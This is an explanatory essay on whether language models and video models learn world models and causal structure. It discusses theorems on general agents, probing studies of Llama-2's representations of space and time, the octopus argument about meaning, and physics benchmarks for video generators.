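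In this setting, a world model means the probability P of reaching each next state after each action. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that sometimes opens a door. We offer it two ways to succeed: either the door opens at most 30 times in the next 100 pulls, or it opens more than 30 times, and the robot has to commit itself with its first action. If we repeat the offer with other numbers, a competent robot will change its choice near the number of openings that it should expect. The choices therefore reveal how often the lever works. By extending this idea, Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query the agent can estimate each P with an error of at most

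√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a lever that works half the time and an agent that performs perfectly on goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the limit rises to about 0.14. But for an event with a probability of 0.01, the limit for the perfect agent is about 0.02, twice the probability itself. The theorem therefore allows even very capable agents to be ignorant about rare events. The paper also proves that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned these probabilities at all.

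Richens and colleagues tested a version of their method in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply to them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This makes the strict condition on success less worrying, at least in small environments. A bigger restriction is that the agent must observe the whole state, which a robot in a real building cannot do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses that restriction.

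The theorem yields a model of what the agent's own actions do, which is more than a model of passively recorded data, but it does not yield all the causes. Richens and colleagues note that if the state contains two variables that change together, the transition probabilities do not generally show which one causes the other. An agent might know exactly how each of its buttons affects our two lights without knowing whether X causes Y, and it would need to know this as well to cope with somebody rewiring the box. Adapting to a new environment therefore requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

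In a footnote to the same paper, Richens and colleagues criticise the use of activation edits as evidence for world models. They warn that expecting a sensible response to such edits comes close to assuming that the agent has a causal model, so the reasoning may be circular. The warning would be justified if researchers simply assumed a sensible response, but in the Othello experiments they measured it. The edits failed with some versions of the game, so the method did not guarantee the result.

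### Learning how to experiment from records

Neither theorem explains how an agent could acquire its causal knowledge. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues studied one route in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023). They trained agents to imitate records of an expert who experimented to find out what affected what, then used the findings to reach a goal. The agents could not act during training. When they could act afterwards, they discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in the records, and applied the same strategy to new sets of variables.

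A learner can therefore learn a method for finding causes without first knowing the causes. For the lights, the method might be to force X on five times and watch Y. If X causes Y, the chance that Y is on all five times is 0.59, compared with 0.03 if it does not. Someone who had learned this method from records of other boxes could use it on ours, although they could not have found the answer from our log.

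In a more complex visual environment, the agents needed explanations in ordinary language during training to learn such strategies. With explanations, they could generalise correctly even from records in which the possible causes always varied together. Lampinen and colleagues also found that language models trained only to predict the next word could apply the strategy to new cases after being given a few examples of experiments with explanations and reasoning.

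These findings do not contradict the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, because the expert's records contained interventions and the agents carried out new ones before they had to use what they found. But the findings count against the inference that a system trained only on records can never discover causes. If it has learned how to experiment and is allowed to act, it can collect the data it was missing.

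### Games without instructions

Current systems face something like this test in ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player receives no instructions and must discover the rules by acting. People can solve all the games. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was about half a percent. In September 2026, the foundation reported a score of 62.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and manages what it can remember. On another harness, which used memory features designed by OpenAI, the same model scored 99.9 percent.

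The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models, and even that figure is strong evidence that a system of this kind can learn from the results of its own actions in unfamiliar games. The gap between the figures is a reason for caution about low scores, because a model that does badly may have trouble keeping track of its earlier experiments rather than trouble drawing causal conclusions from them.

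The score is much weaker evidence about what can be learned from records alone, because OpenAI also trains its models by reinforcement learning, so GPT-6 Astra had practice at acting before it encountered these games. Winning also doesn't require a full model of a game's causes. A player needs to know what the available moves do in the situations that arise on the way to winning, and a collection of local rules like those in Othello-GPT could be enough for that. The theorem about general agents would imply more only if the system could also reach a wide range of other goals in the same game.

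In a more informative test, researchers would wait until the system had mastered a game, then tell it how one rule was about to change and ask it to predict the results of several moves before it made any. A system with a model of the causes could work out the consequences of the new rule, but one that had learned only what its moves usually do would have to play under the new rule before it could adjust.

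## What do text and video record?

Researchers had built the processes behind the data from the games, orbits and sealed boxes, so they knew the rules and what each record left out. Nobody built the process behind web text, whose writers chose what to mention, believed some false things and followed the habits of their language. A sentence about a dog may be evidence about the dog, the writer's beliefs or how people usually write about dogs.

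Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, mention four-legged dogs as a case where the distribution of words may not match the distribution of things, since people rarely write that a dog has four legs. Suppose people describe 10,000 dogs, 20 of which have three legs and the rest four. They mention the number of legs for half of the three-legged dogs, but for only one in a thousand of the others. The descriptions will contain about 10 mentions of three legs and 10 of four, and anyone who treated these mentions as a survey would conclude that about half of all dogs have three legs.

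Text also records false beliefs. A network trained only on medical books from 1850 would learn that bad air from marshes causes malaria. Fiction is a more extreme case. In 2012 Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh reported that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth, so a map recovered from text may show a place that does not exist.

Andreas argues that predicting text well still favours modelling the situation it describes. The events in a story change the state of its world according to rules of physics and social life, not grammar. He suggests that inferring this state may be the only truly reliable way to continue the story. Omissions also give evidence about the state, because sensible instructions never ask anyone to empty an empty beaker. But Andreas thinks his probes probably detect only what the text has said about each object and what those statements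 imply.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller argue that text alone cannot teach meaning. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph. An octopus that has never seen either island taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a new coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus fails here because it cannot connect "stick" or "bear" with any object. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, generated "You're not going to get away with this!" when they prompted it with a similar plea.

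The story relies on a definition of meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate with it. The training text contains only the expressions, so in their view more text would not help.

But a record can determine quantities it does not contain, as the walker's record determined every position. The octopus argument therefore also depends on the claim that text does not determine what people mean, and one of the paper's own examples puts this in doubt. Bender and Koller imagine a network trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, but with no inputs or outputs. They expect that it could not work out what a program does. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get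 the meaning of Java from these, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. That condition seems too strong, because the expected answer in a unit test is itself a token to predict, so training already rewards a network for working out how the program produces it.

Current chatbots give sensible advice about sticks and bears, so the bear example no longer holds as a prediction about behaviour. That does not refute the claim about meaning. Many of these systems have also trained on images and human feedback, and Bender and Koller exempt systems whose data include more than linguistic form. They also anticipated the reply that a large amount of text might be enough. They answered that people always have new things to say, so an octopus without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many responses. Othello-GPT weakens this answer because it kept track of the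 board, which let it handle games it could not have memorised.

### Can a network's words refer to things?

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, separates two parts of meaning that the octopus story combines. Inferential meaning concerns relations between expressions. For example, "she bought a car" implies "she bought a vehicle". Referential meaning connects the word "car" with cars. He thinks most sceptics would accept, if pressed, that language models have inferential meaning. It is harder to say what could give them referential meaning, and philosophers have proposed both internal and external causes.

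The internal proposal relies on the whole pattern of distances between the words in a network's vocabulary. Suppose an English network represents "cat" and "dog" 2 units apart, "dog" and "car" 7 apart, and "cat" and "car" 8 apart. A German network has three words at the same distances. Without a dictionary, we can tell that the word outside the closest pair means "car", and that the nearer of the other two means "dog". If "cat" and "dog" had both been 7 units from "car", we could not have worked out which was which from the distances.

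Researchers have used similarities of this kind across whole vocabularies to extract bilingual dictionaries from separate collections of text. Søgaard argues that they could not have done this if the networks had learned only relations between words. Bender and Koller had already written that if this technique ever matched translation systems trained on paired sentences, the result would seem to contradict their conclusion, although one could also infer that accurate translation does not require understanding.

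Søgaard also cites work that matches the representations of language models with those of image networks and with recordings of brain activity. He calls this "weak" reference, because a picture of a dog is another representation, not the dog itself. An old objection is that matching structures are too easy to find, since one can impose almost any structure on a large enough collection of things. He answers that the network's own measure of distance is fixed in advance, which makes a good match harder to get by luck. Even so, a researcher usually does the matching, so a good match shows that the network's vocabulary contains enough structure to find the right objects, but not that the network finds them itself.

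On the external proposal, a network's words refer to things because of where the words came from, whatever is inside the network. A man's name is James because somebody gave him that name and others picked it up, even if their ideas about him are wrong. In the same way, a network's word "Copenhagen" might refer to the city because the people who wrote its training text belonged to a chain of speakers leading back to the city. On this view, even the octopus could refer to coconuts. Søgaard finds the account too permissive on its own, because even the words of a network that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would refer. Some philosophers hold that chatbots are the only networks whose words refer, because they receive feedback from people. Søgaard objects that fine-tuning might leave a network unchanged, and then one of two identical files would understand language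 while the other would not.

He concludes that both kinds of cause contribute, with internal structure better suited to colours and external chains to proper names. The external account explains the difference between a map of Italy and an equally detailed map of Middle-earth, because only the map of Italy can be traced back to land that somebody visited. But it does little to show whether a network models the process behind its data, because a doctor in 1850 could refer to malaria while being wrong about its cause.

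### Latitudes and dates inside Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, took the idea of a world model literally and tried to extract a map. They ran the names of places, people and works through Llama-2, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict where or when each belonged. These are the results for the largest version, on names left out of the probes' training:

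| Names | Number of names | What the probe predicted | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.885 |
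| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.746 |

More flexible probes did hardly any better. Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons that tracked location or date, and took them as strong evidence that the network uses this information. They claimed to have found only some basic ingredients of a causal model.

They recognised a possible weakness in the map. If the activations recorded only which country a place was in, a probe could learn each country's position from its training examples and put every town near the middle of the right country. To test this, they left a whole country out of the probes' training data. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. The error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, where random guessing would give 0.5. The probes tended to put the missing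 country in the right direction from the others, but not in the right spot.

Barenholtz later showed how much of the high R² could come from knowing the country. A predictor that was given only a place's country, and always guessed that country's average position, scored 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. His comparison of the networks with static word vectors, which contain only word associations, shows what else the networks contained. The figures below are for the same 5,984 places. An "entity vector" records the associations of a specific Wikipedia article instead of the words in its title.

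| Representation | R² (latitude / longitude) | Correlation within countries (latitude / longitude) | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

Barenholtz emphasises that entity vectors match Pythia, a smaller language model, on R². But Pythia's typical error was half that of the entity vectors. R² depends heavily on the worst mistakes, so two representations can have the same score even when one is usually much closer to the correct answer. The entity vectors also had an advantage, because someone had already identified which place each name referred to.

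He then removed from Llama-2's activations everything that could be predicted from a place's country. A new probe could no longer locate places on the globe, but its predictions still correlated with their relative positions within countries, at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed whatever could be predicted from the static word vectors, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. So those vectors lacked most of this information about positions within countries, although a richer record of word associations might contain it.

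When Barenholtz left an entire continent out of the probe's training data, the predictions from every representation were worse than always guessing the average position. This is evidence against a single, uniform map of the globe that a linear probe can read, but the test is severe, because a probe trained without the Americas has to predict longitudes far outside its examples.

### Why word counts contain maps

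The idealised table for the US states contained a map because nearby states had higher co-occurrence values. Four seasons are enough to show how a calculation can extract such a pattern. Suppose these numbers measure how strongly the names of the seasons go together in text:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Spring | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Summer | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
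| Autumn | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Each entry in the table depends only on the gap between two seasons. A standard calculation finds patterns that the table only scales up or down. One is (1, 0, −1, 0). If we multiply each row by this pattern, entry by entry, and add up the products in each row, we get (4, 0, −4, 0), which is four times the original. Another is (0, 1, 0, −1). Using the first pattern as a horizontal coordinate and the second as a vertical one puts winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order.

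*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* predicts a similar circle for the months and finds one both in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside a language model. Deleting every sentence that mentioned two months did not eliminate the circle. The paper attributes this to a hidden variable, the time of year, which affects many other words. For example, "January" and "February" both occur near "snow", even if they never occur together.

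If a simple table of word counts yields a map, the sceptic can fairly deny that the map required a sophisticated network. But this doesn't show that the map is only about words, because the calendar and the weather partly determine the structure of the counts. As with the walker, a model of the data can recover states of the world without recovering their causes. The circle of months, for example, contains no information about what would happen to the seasons if the Earth's axis were upright.

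Researchers continue to find such structure in newer systems. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used commercial systems that turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They subtracted the lists for early texts from those for late ones to get a time axis, then ranked other texts along it. This put American presidential speeches from 1988 to 2019 in roughly the right order. For news articles, they planned a control that built the axis from randomly assigned texts, to check that the ordering was not due to chance. That control does not show that a network added anything beyond word associations, since articles from 2020 and 2025 mention different people and events.

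A more informative comparison would use places whose associations point to the wrong location, as Barenholtz recommends. Réunion is an island near Madagascar, but it is part of France and much of its official vocabulary is French. A representation that separated where a place is from what people write about it should put Réunion in the Indian Ocean. Researchers could also describe an invented town 200 kilometres east of a real one and check whether a probe placed it correctly. With a network that answers questions, which static vectors do not, they could also edit the represented location and see whether its answers about distance, climate and time zone all changed to match.

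### Do language models only repeat causal claims?

Unlike lists of coordinates, text also contains statements about causes. In 2023 Matej Zečević and colleagues argued in *Causal Parrots* that this is why language models can appear to reason about causes. In one of their examples, someone with altitude and temperature readings from many towns would find that higher towns are colder, but would need further assumptions or experiments to establish which variable affects the other. A language model can give the answer without readings, because encyclopedias already state that air gets colder with height. On their account, the model has learned correlations between statements of causal facts and repeats them without having a causal model.

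This is a good reason to distrust correct answers to familiar questions, but text may still contain the information needed to learn about causes, because it also reports experiments. Suppose the log of the two lights came with a note: "I connected a battery to X, and Y came on nine times in ten." Although the note consists of words, it is data about doing, in Pearl's sense, so the Causal Hierarchy Theorem does not rule out learning about causes from it.

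Writing about malaria includes both repeated opinion and experimental evidence that contradicts it. The theory that marsh air caused the disease correctly predicted that draining marshes would reduce it. But in 1900 two doctors, Louis Sambon and George Low, spent the malarial season near Rome, sleeping in a hut that kept out mosquitoes but not the air, and stayed healthy. A collection that included both the old medical books and reports of this experiment would contain strong evidence against the marsh-air theory. A network trained on that collection might still repeat the error if it went by the number of statements on each side. To avoid this, it would have to give the experiment more weight than the repeated opinion.

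Only new cases can separate reasoning from repetition, since no one can have already written down the answer. In 2025 Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues adapted a test that psychologists use with children. A machine lights up when certain objects are on it, and the player chooses which objects to try before deciding which ones matter. In one version any one of these objects is enough, while in the other they must all be on the machine together. Someone who tested the objects one at a time in the second version would never see it light up, and might wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

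The language models handled the first kind of rule reliably but had systematic trouble with the second, even when the evidence supported it equally well. Adults showed a similar bias. The models' bias weakened when the researchers had them generate explicit hypotheses and eliminate those that did not fit. Since the objects and their effects were invented, simple repetition cannot explain the successes. The failures suggest that the models had learned an expectation about how causes usually work and relied on it too much. The models tested were from early 2025, and GPT-6 Astra's later results in games without instructions suggest that newer models may no longer have this weakness.

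### What a camera leaves out

In one respect video is more like a thermometer reading than like text, because a camera records a scene without anyone choosing words to describe it. Video can also settle some questions that the position sensor could not. For example, a film of the spring and the pendulum would show which was which.

But a camera records light, not mass, force or distance. A toy car 10 centimetres high, filmed from 1 metre away, fills as much of the picture as a 4-metre lorry at 40 metres. A still image may not distinguish them. A film might, if they fell off a ledge as high as themselves. Under gravity, the fall takes

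time = √(2 × height / g),

which is 0.14 seconds for the toy and 0.90 seconds for the lorry. A viewer who knew about gravity could work out the size from the speed of the fall. Slowing the film of the toy by a factor of about 6.3 would make the two falls match again. The playback speed is part of the observation function, and a video from the web may not state it.

Videos can contain a lot of physical information that no single frame shows, such as the relative masses of objects. A hollow ball and a solid one can look identical while they roll. If one of them hits another ball, the changes in speed of the two colliding balls reveal the ratio of their masses, though not either mass by itself.

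*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* notes that pixels do not explicitly represent permanence, causality or physical constraints. It still describes web video as the best large-scale source of physical experience, because all of these affect what appears on the screen. The difficulty is separating them from changes in lighting, texture and viewpoint. The paper also warns that a fixed collection may never include the events that matter most for safety, such as rare equipment failures. People choose what to film, just as they choose what to mention in text.

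### Physical laws or the nearest example?

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested what video generators learn. They trained diffusion models from scratch on videos from a simple two-dimensional simulator, in which objects moved at constant speed, collided or followed the curve of a thrown ball. The models received the first few frames and generated the rest. This is close to the experiment needed in the coffee-cup example, but it varies speeds and sizes instead of camera angles.

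The generated motion was almost perfect when speeds and sizes stayed within the range of the training videos. Outside that range, the errors were about ten times larger or more, and neither larger networks nor more videos of the same kind solved the problem. The networks did better when a test combined familiar elements in new ways. In scenes with several interacting objects, increasing the number of scene types in training from 6 to 60 reduced the share of physically abnormal videos from 67 to 10 percent.

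The mistakes suggested that the networks were imitating similar training films instead of applying a general rule. When each colour had always appeared with the same shape in training, a network shown a new combination could change the object's shape to suit its colour. Colour seemed to have the most influence on which films the networks imitated, followed by size, speed and then shape.

The sceptics' argument about zero-weight contexts explains why training did not correct these errors, but not why they occurred. A rule as simple as "keep moving at the same speed" fitted every film of uniform motion and would have worked at new speeds, but the networks' inductive bias led them to a different solution. The result may not apply to generators trained on the web, because their examples are much more varied, and the improvement from 6 to 60 scene types shows that variety can matter a great deal.

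Tests on real films also found a gap between appearance and physics. In January 2025 Saman Motamed and colleagues introduced Physics-IQ, which compares generated videos with recordings of real events, such as a falling object or a spreading liquid. A score of 100 means a generated video matches the recording as well as a second take of the same event would. All eight original entries scored less than a third of that. OpenAI's Sora produced some of the most realistic videos but had one of the lowest physics scores. Later that year, the developers of MAGI-1 reported a score of 56 when their model continued a stretch of real video. Starting from several frames helps, because one frame does not show how fast anything is moving.

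A network can also detect a physical impossibility without drawing the correct outcome. V-JEPA, from Meta, predicts abstract summaries of missing parts of a film instead of their pixels. Quentin Garrido and colleagues showed it pairs of films, one possible and one impossible, as when an object vanishes behind a screen. On one set of films in early 2025, V-JEPA's prediction errors were larger for the impossible film in 98 percent of pairs, with no training on the task. A few months later, on a harder set called IntPhys 2, most of the systems tested scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The earlier result is therefore evidence that V-JEPA learned some simple regularities, such as objects continuing to exist, but not that it understands physics in general.

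### Adding actions to the record

Ordinary video shows what people did without listing their actions as a separate variable. Some definitions of a world model require that variable, including the one in *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Recording actions makes it possible for a network to learn their effects, but does not guarantee that it will learn them correctly. Careful drivers brake when the road ahead is dangerous. A network trained on their recordings could associate braking with danger, just as the drug was associated with survival in the hospital's records, and might predict poorly what would happen if a driver did not brake. The recordings are much more informative when drivers or robots sometimes try different actions in similar situations.

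V-JEPA 2 learned from both ordinary video and recorded actions. In 2025 Meta trained it on more than a million hours of web video, then used fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it how a robot arm's movements change what the camera sees. The system could then plan how arms in two other laboratories should pick up objects and place them to match a goal picture, without training data from those laboratories.

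That is good evidence that knowledge from watching can reduce the amount of acting a system needs, but weaker evidence that the system has a general model of physics. To pick up a cup, it has to predict the effects of its own movements in fairly ordinary conditions. A harder test would be to tell the system that the cup is now full of lead, which the camera could not show, and have it predict the effects of the same movements.
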